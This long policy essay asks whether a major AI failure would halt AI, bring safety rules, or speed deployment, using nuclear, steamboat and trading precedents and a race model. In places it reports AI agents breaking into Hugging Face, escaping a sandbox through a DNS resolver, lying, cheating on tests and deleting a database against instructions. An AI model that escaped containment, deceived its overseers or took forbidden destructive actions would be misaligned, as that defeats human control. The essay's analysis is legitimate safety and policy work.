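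Counting reactors in operation, as Makarin and colleagues do, probably overstates how suddenly Chernobyl changed things, because a reactor takes years to build. If few reactors opened in 1987, one reason is that few utilities had ordered any in the late 1970s. Oil had also become much cheaper shortly before the accident, which made nuclear power less attractive. Chernobyl clearly harmed the industry, but some of the sudden drop must have had earlier causes.

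Makarin and colleagues also found that the nuclear industry's competitors took advantage of the accident. Fossil fuel companies gave more money to members of Congress after Chernobyl, and their donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. AI has many opponents, but it is hard to think of a competitor with as much money and political influence as the oil and coal industries had in the 1980s. A disaster might therefore do less lasting political damage to AI than Chernobyl did to nuclear power, unless people who feared for their jobs organised as effectively as those industries did.

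An accident can still turn a temporary decline into a lasting one. High interest rates did not last, and US electricity demand kept growing by about 3% a year until the early 1990s, yet utilities ordered no more reactors. Koomey and Hultman accept that the rules introduced after Three Mile Island raised costs and delayed some plants under construction. The industry had also assured Americans that such an accident could not happen, and it lost credibility when one did. Csereklyei finds that countries already building reactors tend to continue, which suggests that a country that stops may struggle to restart. An accident's effect is also likely to last in the country where it happens.

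Nuclear accidents plausibly slowed reactor construction in the United States, but their effect is hard to separate from that of cheap gas. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the long gap in construction largely to gas looking like a better investment and to the delays builders had faced in the 1970s and 1980s. The association is an industry group with an interest in playing down the accidents, although it does call Three Mile Island a major setback.

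Nuclear power remained in use worldwide. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* counts 420 operating reactors in 1989 and 443 in 2019. Growth almost stopped, but openings in some countries more than offset closures in others.

The biggest difference between the nuclear case and AI is timing. Three Mile Island happened when US utilities had too much capacity and had almost stopped ordering reactors. In 2026, AI companies were still expanding, and businesses' reported use of AI was still rising. An accident in 1973, when utilities ordered 42 reactors, would have been a much better guide to how a disaster could affect AI now. Nuclear history is good evidence that an accident can prolong a slump, but much weaker evidence that one can end a boom.

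### Airships after the Hindenburg

The end of passenger airships looks more like what Wooldridge fears. The Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey on May 6, 1937, and 36 people died. Newsreel cameras filmed it, and regular passenger service by airship never resumed.

However, airships had been in trouble for years. Britain gave up its programme after the R101 crash killed 48 people in 1930, and 73 died when the US Navy lost the Akron in 1933. By 1937 a single German company ran the transatlantic passenger service with two airships, and aeroplanes began carrying passengers across the North Atlantic two years later. These conditions were close to ideal for abandoning a technology, because very few people had to make the decision and a faster substitute was about to arrive. Even so, the US Navy used smaller airships for patrols in the Second World War.

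Airships are at most evidence that one horrifying event can end a technology that was already close to failing. AI agents, by contrast, have several large suppliers and a great many users, and no newer technology is about to replace them.

### Whether public attention could be enough

Some people who want AI stopped now argue that this won't require a disaster. They say that comparisons with Chernobyl or the terrorist attacks of September 11 are misleading, because politicians could respond after those events, whereas a single AI failure could kill everyone, including the politicians. Once politicians understood this, they would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. It might therefore be enough to get more people to pay attention, and smaller scares such as the break-in at Hugging Face could help, as could open letters or anger about lost jobs.

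Taking a danger seriously can start a race to build a technology as easily as it can end one. The atomic bomb is the best precedent for the view that a disaster would turn society against AI, since governments understood how destructive it would be before anyone had detonated one, but they responded by building it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on how to do it.

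The argument also depends on people accepting that AI could kill everyone, a possibility that even some of AI's harshest critics do not give much weight. Marcus, for instance, says he does not worry much about extinction. Congress received plenty of alarming news about AI in the summer of 2026, but the Senate's safety bills still stalled. Attention may keep growing, but many people change their minds about a danger only when they can picture it vividly. A film could help them do so, as *The China Syndrome* did in 1979, though a real accident reinforced that film's message within two weeks of its release.

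### What a backlash would need

The event would have to frighten people who do not normally think about AI. It would not necessarily have to kill many people, since Three Mile Island killed no one. Csereklyei cites the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that people see nuclear risk as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood. Many people could see an AI agent that way too, particularly if it harmed someone in an ordinary place such as a car or a hospital.

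The public would also have to hear about the disaster. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. The accident ranks above Three Mile Island on the international scale of nuclear accidents, but it happened at a military site and received very little coverage. A serious AI failure inside an army or an intelligence agency might receive just as little.

People would then have to agree that AI was responsible. Responsibility was easy to establish with a burning reactor, but it could be much harder with software. One reader of the LessWrong post imagines a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. Some experts blame an AI for hacking the controls, while others suspect human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later, the evidence that an AI did it is fairly convincing, but nobody knows which AI, and the explosion is no longer news. Hugging Face had a milder version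 of this problem until OpenAI came forward. A company facing blame for thousands of deaths might be slower to do so.

Finally, a public authority would need the power to act on people's anger. Governments could stop nuclear power because a reactor is large, costs billions and cannot legally operate without a licence. Italy had only four plants to close. It is uncertain whether any government has comparable control over AI agents, and a government that had it might not use it. Sweden had a clear cause, a referendum result and the legal power to close its reactors, but it was still running most of them thirty years later.

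## The view that a failure would bring safety rules and continued use

Many technologies have killed large numbers of people and spread anyway, because governments and companies made rules that reduced the danger to a level the public would tolerate. People who expect the same of AI think a bad failure would bring new checks on AI agents, some of them strict, while use of the agents kept growing. Steamboats and automated trading, which they cite as precedents, resemble AI more than nuclear power does in one respect, because many private users made a lot of money from them and did not want to stop.

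### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but over decades. A better model can arrive overnight, but a hospital still has to find a use for it, test it, retrain its staff and satisfy a regulator.

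They expect the delay to be longest where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

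Narayanan and Kapoor predict safeguards rather than a retreat from autonomy. They argue that requiring a person to approve every action would remove most of the benefit of automation, and that the reviewer would either approve actions without really checking them or lose the business to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving an agent access only to what its task needs.

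Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to step in where companies neglect safety. Companies cut corners when other people bear the losses, and in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation they stopped competing this way once rules made them bear those losses themselves. But Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that a backlash after accidents badly hampered nuclear power in many countries. A technology can therefore be normal in their sense and still meet the reaction that Wooldridge fears for AI.

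The 2026 break-ins led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise part of their argument. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity. They now want laws that make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and standards for how the companies organise their safety work.

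The first admission is serious because the original account relied heavily on self-interest to keep companies careful, with regulation to fill the gaps. OpenAI had a lot to lose, yet it ran its hacking tests with its monitoring switched off. The monitoring that the labs added afterwards fits the account better, since it is a guardrail that followed a failure.

### Exploding steamboat boilers

Steamboats carried passengers and freight on the Mississippi and its tributaries, and their boilers exploded regularly. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes an estimate that explosions killed 3,270 people across the United States between 1816 and 1848. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The drive shaft powered the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so the pumps stopped when the boat did. The crew kept the fires burning to save time, so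 the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, and several other western legislatures copied it. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes these laws as virtually ineffective because they covered only travel within each state.

Congress took up steamboat boiler safety in stages, after a series of fatal explosions. The Aetna blew up in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, but a bill for an inquiry failed in the House. In 1830 an explosion on the Helen McGregor near Memphis killed about 60. The government then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers, in what historians consider the first federal research grant, and the researchers deliberately blew some up in a quarry. A safety bill still failed in 1832. The House acted on a bill the Senate had already passed only after the Moselle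 exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151.

The 1838 law was a poor one. Congress told inspectors to examine boats "when called upon for that purpose" and gave them no standard for passing or failing a boiler. The owner paid $5 for each inspection, which was the inspector's only income from the work, so inspectors had little reason to be strict. Many only looked the boiler over, which could not show whether it would hold. The law also treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

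More explosions followed, including seven that killed over 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed its second law, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. That count either covers the whole country or is too high, because the figures in Langlois and colleagues work out to about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852.

This time Congress built an organisation to enforce the law. Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* describes nine supervising inspectors, whom the president appointed, with local inspectors under them. U.S. Congress also barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamboat until it complied. The main technical change was a yearly pressure test:

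1. The inspector filled the boiler with water and pumped in more until the pressure reached one and a half times the level at which the boat would run.
2. A boiler meant to run at 100 pounds per square inch therefore had to withstand 150.
3. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split during the test without the violent expansion of steam that killed people.

No boiler could run above 110 pounds per square inch. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it. Inspectors could license engineers and pilots.

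Langlois and colleagues give yearly rates of explosions and deaths on the western rivers, along with estimates of traffic. Multiplying them produces these totals, in which a person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838, before federal rules | 63 | 735 | 3.0 billion | 246 |
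| 1839–1852, under the first law | 151 | 1,557 | 16.9 billion | 92 |
| 1853–1860, under the second law | 47 | 578 | 20.8 billion | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues could not detect any effect of the first law. Travel was already becoming safer as builders improved the machinery and engineers learned what made boilers burst. A separate pump that kept working at the dock came into wide use shortly before 1852. The second law seems to have reduced explosions. If the earlier trend had continued, the western rivers would have had about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860, nearly three times the actual number. This estimate is rough because eight years is a short period and the benefit looks largest at first and had shrunk by 1860.

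Passengers kept travelling by steamboat throughout. The deadliest years in the table were 1838, 1850 and 1852, and traffic rose by at least 10% in the year after each. The region's population was growing fast, so the totals could hide some people who gave up steamboats out of fear, but there cannot have been very many. Traffic levelled off only after 1857.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

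By 2010, software placed a large share of the orders on American stock markets. On the afternoon of May 6 that year, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. A few well-known shares briefly traded for a cent. The federal regulators for stocks and futures traced the "flash crash" to a program selling $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the S&P 500, at a pace set by trading volume regardless of price. Other programs began trading the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster.

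The regulators' account is not the only one. US prosecutors later charged a trader in London who had placed orders that day without intending to carry them out. Under either account, automated systems turned a large sale into a panic faster than people could intervene.

The first new rule took effect in about five weeks. It paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these "circuit breakers" as an example of regulating a new danger when it appears. A pause like this starts only after a bad trade has gone through, however, so from 2013 exchanges replaced it with price bands that block the trade itself. For a large company's shares, the bands usually work like this:

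1. A computer averages the price of recent trades over five minutes. Suppose the result is $40.
2. It sets limits 5% below and above that price, at $38 and $42, and keeps updating them as the average moves.
3. A faulty program sends an order to sell a huge number of shares at any price. The exchange will fill the order at $38 or more, but not at $37.99.
4. If buyers do not take up the shares on offer at $38 within 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange stops trading in it for five minutes.
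5. Trading restarts with an auction that collects orders from everyone and finds a single price.

The programs still place orders without human approval, but the exchange limits how much damage they can do before someone notices.

Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, had an accident on August 1, 2012, after a technician copied new software to only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an obsolete program, which a reused setting switched back on. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Investors had to rescue the firm, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

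A rule already in force could have prevented most of this. Since 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, had required brokers to run pre-trade risk controls. These programs check each order before it leaves the firm and reject any that would break a limit on price, size or total money at risk. But like the first steamboat law, the rule had not been enough to make everyone careful. The commission found that Knight's controls were inadequate and fined it $12 million.

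The price bands had faults too. On August 24, 2015, they caused almost 1,300 trading halts, many of them in funds whose prices then became even harder to work out. The exchanges later adjusted the rules.

Automated trading survived both accidents easily, and markets did not go back to floor trading. The consulting firm TABB Group estimated that high-frequency trading, in which programs may hold a share for less than a second, fell from about 60% of US share trading in 2009 to about half in 2012. Calmer markets and thinner profits probably explain much of that decline. High-frequency trading is also only one kind of automated trading, and pension funds and other slower investors use software to place their orders too. In futures markets, the regulator's staff found that the share of automated orders rose between 2013 and 2018.

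This precedent is closer to AI agents than steamboats are, since it involves software that acts faster than anyone can supervise it. But the harm was milder and, unlike that of a boiler explosion, could be partly reversed. The losses were financial and fell largely on professionals, and the exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades of the flash crash.

### Why accidents tend to produce rules

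Political scientists have studied why a disaster sometimes leads quickly to a law that had been stalled for years. John Kingdon interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He found that specialists develop proposals over many years and wait for an occasion to use them, and that people rarely start with a problem and then work out an answer. The occasion, which he calls a policy window, comes when politicians are worried about a problem, a workable proposal exists and the political mood is favourable, all at once. Windows tend to close quickly, usually before anyone can draft a new proposal.

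In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Such an event draws attention, but Birkland found that its effect on policy depends on who is ready to use it. In the United States, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation after earthquakes, but hurricanes had no comparable group. Congress had argued over oil spills for about 15 years when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and it passed the law that phased in double hulls 17 months after the grounding.

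The steamboat laws fit this account well, because the Senate already had a bill when the Moselle exploded. The break-ins fit it only partly. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Congressman Ted Lieu, who introduced an AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran and named the Hugging Face incident as an example of what it was for. Congress had a problem and plenty of drafts, but it lacked what Kingdon calls the politics.

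Neither theory implies that the winning proposal will be mild. Sweden had a strong movement against nuclear power before Three Mile Island, so the proposal ready in 1979 was to phase out reactors. If the best-organised group after an AI disaster wanted a recall of all agents, the same process could produce a halt. At the moment, the AI companies are unusually well prepared. If a disaster happened soon, Congress would already have Amodei's outline and the September accord, while proposals for giving up agents would be much less detailed.

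### Late rules and weak rules

The steamboat precedent suggests that society can adapt too slowly to prevent many more deaths. Congress took 28 years after the Aetna explosion to pass a law that worked, and in the last 22 of those years nearly 2,300 people died in explosions on the western rivers alone. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that regulators sometimes move far more quickly, as they did after the flash crash. That was probably because stock markets already had a regulator with the power to act and a small number of exchanges that could carry out its orders, while steamboats had neither. AI agents in banks, aircraft or hospitals would come under existing regulators, but an agent that does many kinds of tasks on the open internet might not come under any of them.

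People also need to know what went wrong before they can write a sensible rule. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 487 records of failures and demonstrated weaknesses in AI agents, including a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after repeated instructions to change nothing. It says that general databases of AI incidents do not consistently record details such as which tools and passwords an agent had, though these often explain the harm. Companies can also keep failures to themselves, which stops others from learning from them. At a panel on the break-ins, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an AI law organisation, said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for compulsory reporting before the next major incident.

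Industries influence the rules that govern them. Western steamboat owners wanted the 1852 law to shift the cost of inspections to the government, and it did. They also persuaded Congress to drop a provision that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. Officials can also make mistakes on their own. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the Treasury introduced a controversial patented safety device that river engineers resisted. The law still coincided with far fewer explosions. Owners had an interest in preventing explosions, and some of what they asked for, such as licences for engineers, also helped passengers. Industry influence is most worrying where a company can profit from a risk that other people bear.

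Kapoor and Narayanan would make companies liable for the harm their agents do. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers liability after the event inadequate and in some respects perverse. Society relies on developers to discover what their models can do, and a company that expects lawsuits may prefer not to investigate closely. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating the risks. The history of steamboat regulation gives this some support, since the 1838 law exposed negligent owners to lawsuits and had no measurable effect, while the 1852 law required boilers to be tested in advance.

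Governments also may not do their part. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, which means preparing hospitals, power grids and other likely targets to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose restrictions on which models companies may release, mainly because rivals can match the best models within months. But they concede that the US government has done little to build resilience, and they expect it to end up taking more drastic and less effective measures if this neglect continues. "Rules and continued use" is therefore partly a recommendation and only partly a forecast.

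There may be some accidents that no rule could prevent. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in systems with many parts that affect each other quickly, small faults will eventually combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Viewpoint*, apply this to AI systems that interact directly with one another and conclude that such an accident will eventually happen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies the term to the Hugging Face break-in. The term is perhaps too generous to OpenAI, whose staff had seen some of the warning signs weeks earlier. Even if some accidents are inevitable, rules can still reduce their number. Boilers kept exploding after 1852, but at about a quarter of the previous rate per mile.

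Successful rules can encourage people to hand over more control. Passengers who see an inspection certificate may board a boat they would otherwise have avoided, and a bank whose AI agents run inside strict limits may give them bigger jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a benefit and cite a 2000 US law on electronic signatures that helped online commerce grow. But total harm can rise even when each use is safer, if use grows enough. Between the two steamboat laws, deaths per mile were less than half the earlier rate, yet average annual deaths rose from 92 to 111 because people travelled so much more. Under the stronger law, the average fell to 72. If AI agents do ten times as many tasks, a rule that halves the failures per task will still leave five times as many failures.

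### When a failure cannot be undone

People can learn from accidents only if they survive them and can still change course. Steamboat boilers exploded 214 times on the western rivers from 1831 to 1852, the year Congress adopted a rule that worked. Suppose each explosion had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of irreversible catastrophe. The chance of getting through all 214 safely would have been about 81%, which is too low if everyone's life is at stake. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and nobody knows the right number for AI, but the calculation shows how learning slowly from failures becomes dangerous even when each one is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

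AI failures may also be less independent than boiler explosions. One weak boiler did not make others burst, but thousands of companies can run agents on the same model and share its faults. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the danger of relying on a single product, which is partly why they want many competing models and many layers of defence. They also mention cases in which their optimism could prove wrong, such as one company's agent controlling nearly every consumer device, or an obscure user's agent escaping and copying itself. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

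Their main reply is that the worst failure will not come first. An AI system has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a dangerous flaw should show up while the harm is still small. Kapoor and Narayanan think the break-ins support this, because the agents' behaviour became public when they were far from causing serious harm and very bad at hiding what they had done. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response concerned with superintelligent AI, suggests that the original essay is popular because people would like it to be true. That may well explain its popularity, but it does not show that the essay is wrong.

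A better argument is that the break-ins could hardly have shown anything else, because people hear about the agents that leave tracks. A more capable agent that hid its actions would not appear in the evidence until much later, if at all. The agents at Hugging Face also did not start with minor jobs. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so no cautious customer had a chance to find its flaws first. Slow adoption offers very little protection against failures that begin inside a lab, and people would have to write the safety rules before the accident that normally prompts them.

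## The view that a failure would change little or speed AI up

People who hold this view think that AI companies would have strong reasons to carry on after a failure, and that the public would misread it or move on. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) studied how automated systems can go wrong together, as when two pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. He thought such failures were unlikely to slow the deployment of AI, but that a limited catastrophe might if it was blatant enough, depending on how serious it was, how clearly experts could explain it, and whether the public demanded action.

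Many people who make this argument today want governments to stop the development of more capable AI. They think it is dangerous to wait for a disaster to persuade everyone else.

### Why some opponents of AI do not count on a disaster

*Will there be warning shots?* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI much more capable than people would kill everyone if anyone built it with today's methods. The supplement lists cases in which AI systems had already lied, cheated on tests and tried to escape in laboratory experiments, and describes humanity's response as "a collective shrug".

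On this view, people would draw the wrong lesson from a survivable disaster. An AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so the disaster would come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a bioweapon, AI labs could argue that they had to quickly build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI labs can learn from accidents as engineers do. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA understood its spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line. Six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, a lab typically retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

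The 2026 break-ins tested these claims, with mixed results. The supplement had predicted, "When the AIs try a little harder to escape tomorrow, it won't be news." But the Hugging Face break-in made international news, and over 1,100 lab employees signed an open letter within a week of OpenAI's disclosure. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, observed that the mood in AI policy seemed to be shifting even though little about the hack was new.

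The supplement was closer to the truth about learning from accidents. OpenAI announced stronger security for its tests in August, but on September 20 another agent got out of a closed environment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, explains that the agent could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical address of a website, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI could identify this gap precisely, much as NASA identified its wiring, but training agents not to look for gaps is harder.

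Other campaigners argue that an event works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it means. If an AI system in charge of intensive-care equipment decided that several thousand patients would be better off dead and killed them, the news would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut, another might blame a faulty software update, and a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest. These campaigners therefore want to teach the public about AI's dangers beforehand, and they consider it callous to hope for deaths that might make this easier.

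ChatGPT, a favourite example of a warning that worked, is an awkward one because it also set off a boom in AI investment and use. Many people had firmly believed that a computer could not hold a conversation until they watched one do it. A surprise like this can frighten some people and attract many more to AI.

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* also raises the worry that political groups now live in such different information environments that they may not hear the same warning. The AP-NORC poll after the break-ins gives some reason to doubt this, because majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

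### Eight conditions for a warning to work

Some campaigners for a halt have set out eight conditions for a warning to succeed. They count a warning as successful only if it leads to effective action against superintelligence, which is a much higher standard than a new safety rule. The table applies the conditions to a cyberattack in which AI helps to cut off fuel, power or water.

| Condition | What it requires | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
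|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening | Probably met, since hackers already attack infrastructure and AI agents can run much of an intrusion |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent something worse | Probably met, because the necessary AI already exists |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Met if the attack disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough for people to experience it as one moment | Doubtful, because attacks may get worse gradually |
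| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Doubtful, because experts and films have predicted it for years |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, rightly or wrongly | Fairly likely, because agents often work at a speed that gives them away |
| Causing backlash | It turns people against AI development | Unlikely, because victims will want AI for defence |
| Response available | Someone has a suitable policy ready | Depends on earlier preparation |

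A technically impressive attack doesn't always alarm the public. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down and paid a $4.4 million ransom, and drivers rushed to fill their tanks. An AI agent could alarm millions of people with an attack no more sophisticated than that one.

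Attributing a failure to AI may be less certain than the table suggests. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and weeks later it was still unclear whether AI had played any part. Even if AI were involved, people would probably be angry at the attacker if a hostile country carried out the attack during a wider crisis.

Almost any event looks unlikely to meet all eight conditions if they are treated as independent. If each had a 70% chance of being met, an event would meet all eight only about 6% of the time. But the conditions are linked, because an attack that shuts off a city's water for a month is both more visceral and more surprising than one that lasts an hour. Milder reforms also need fewer of the conditions. The Exxon Valdez spill, for example, came as little surprise after years of argument in Congress, but it still led to a law. The list is therefore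 more useful for explaining why a halt is unlikely than for predicting whether a failure would produce guardrails.

### How alarm becomes demand for defensive AI

Backlash is the condition that an infrastructure attack is least likely to meet. A water company that has just lost control of its pumps needs protection immediately. Halting AI development would not disarm attackers who already have open-weight models, whereas AI tools could help the company find its weaknesses before the next attack. The company might therefore have good reason to buy more AI even if it would prefer a world with less of it.

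Hugging Face was in a similar position. When it tried to analyse the attack with a commercial language model, the model refused on safety grounds, according to *When guardrails go wrong*. It then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could also run on its own computers without sending sensitive records to another company.

Nvidia then launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 companies and other organisations that promised to develop and share open tools for protecting software and agents. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* traces the group to frustration that Hugging Face could not use the best American models. It adds that the Trump administration had required OpenAI and Anthropic to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. The industry could thus cite a failure of autonomous AI as a reason to loosen an existing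 guardrail.

Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. That is probably right, because Nvidia profits when more companies run AI models, but Hugging Face did have a real problem. A guardrail is badly designed if it stops a defender from reading its own logs while the attacker works without one. Fixing it would increase the use of AI in security and might also reduce the damage from the next break-in.

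Companies can also slow AI development in one area while relying more on AI in another. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in some training but also predicted that models would soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

A frightening failure may even work as advertising. Lawfare argues that OpenAI turned the break-in to its advantage, but does not suggest that OpenAI staged it. Lawfare borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims, so that warnings about AI's dangers also promote its power. Any effect on sales is hard to test because AI use was growing before July.

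### A race in which the size of the disaster cancels out

Demand for defence might explain why customers would keep buying AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* tries to explain why developers would keep building it. Its mathematical model has two players, which it treats as rival countries, though the same reasoning could apply to companies. Whichever player deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI) first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The model uses five quantities:

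- V is the value of AGI if it works safely.
- π is the probability that it is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research. (It has nothing to do with circles.)
- I is what the leader spends to deploy it.
- D is the harm that each player suffers if it is unsafe.
- S is the follower's share of the value, from 0 to 1.

On average, the players can expect these payoffs:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

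Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A disaster costs both players the same, so the term (1 − π)D appears in both lines. To decide whether to lead or follow, a player subtracts the follower's payoff from the leader's:

Advantage of leading: (1 − 2S)πV − I

The size of the disaster, D, drops out because the follower cannot avoid the disaster by staying out. D therefore gives neither player a reason to let the other go first.

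Suppose AGI would be worth $50 billion, has an 80% chance of being safe and costs $10 billion to deploy. The winner takes everything, so S is 0, and a disaster would cost each player $200 billion. The leader can expect a gain of 40 (80% of 50), a loss of 40 from a possible disaster (20% of 200) and a cost of 10. The follower gains nothing and faces the same expected loss of 40. The results are below, in billions of dollars, along with what happens if the disaster becomes twice as bad:

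| | D = 200 | D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected payoff | −10 | −50 |
| Follower's expected payoff | −40 | −80 |
| Advantage of leading | 30 | 30 |

Each player would deploy even though it expected to lose money, because following would be worse. Both would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get zero.

The paper calls the range of AGI values in which a player prefers to lead despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In the example, this range runs from $12.5 billion to $62.5 billion. If D, the harm from a disaster, doubles, the upper limit rises to $112.5 billion and the lower limit stays the same, so a worse disaster widens the range in which the players deploy at an expected loss.

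### When a warning would speed up the race

A warning could bring deployment forward if each player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Each player then expects a higher chance of disaster if the rival goes first, so the harm from a disaster, D, no longer cancels out when the player compares leading with following. The advantage of leading grows by D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of disaster.

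Suppose a player gives its own AI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 78%. With D at $200 billion, that difference adds $4 billion to the advantage of leading, and the player would deploy once AGI was worth $7.5 billion instead of $12.5 billion. If a warning persuaded the player that D was $400 billion, it would deploy at $2.5 billion. The more a player feared a disaster, the sooner it would deploy, provided it trusted itself more than its competitors.

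But a lab can also learn from a warning that its own AI is less safe than it thought, as several labs did from the 2026 break-ins. If the player in the example cut its estimate for its own AI to 78% and gave its rival 80%, it would wait until AGI was worth about $18 billion. A larger D would then make it wait longer. So the effect of a warning depends partly on whose system failed, a factor the paper's discussion of warning shots leaves out.

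### How liability changes the result

Liability works because it falls only on the leader, so no matching cost to the follower cancels it out. Suppose a government makes the leader pay $150 billion if its AI proves unsafe. With a 20% chance of that, the expected cost is $30 billion, which eliminates the advantage of leading.

A liability of $200 billion, equal to D, would delay deployment until AGI was worth $62.5 billion, enough to cover the leader's own risk. The paper recommends twice D, which in the example would raise the threshold to $112.5 billion and make the leader account for the harm to both players. It concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller amounts would still help. The leader would have to set the money aside before deployment, because a court could not collect anything after an extinction. The leader would forfeit the money by deploying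 without an independent safety certificate.

The paper predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself, but it accepts that one severe enough to make governments impose liability or force the winner to share its gains could do so. The prediction that warnings would fail therefore depends on politics, which the paper's equations do not cover.

### Where the race model may not fit

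The winner-take-all assumption describes today's AI market poorly. Several companies sell competing agents, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that rivals can match the best models within months. If the follower in the example kept 40% of the value, the leader's expected payoff would be −26 and the follower's −24, so waiting would be slightly better. According to the paper, AGI would be different because it would give the first country to build it military and economic dominance. That may be true of AGI, but the argument is much less convincing for a new version of a customer-service agent.

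The assumption that a disaster harms all labs equally is even weaker for visible failures. A disaster that killed everyone would harm them equally, but one that people survive usually costs the responsible company more than its rivals, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. This extra cost has the same effect as a liability. The cancellation therefore applies least well to warning shots, which are survivable by definition.

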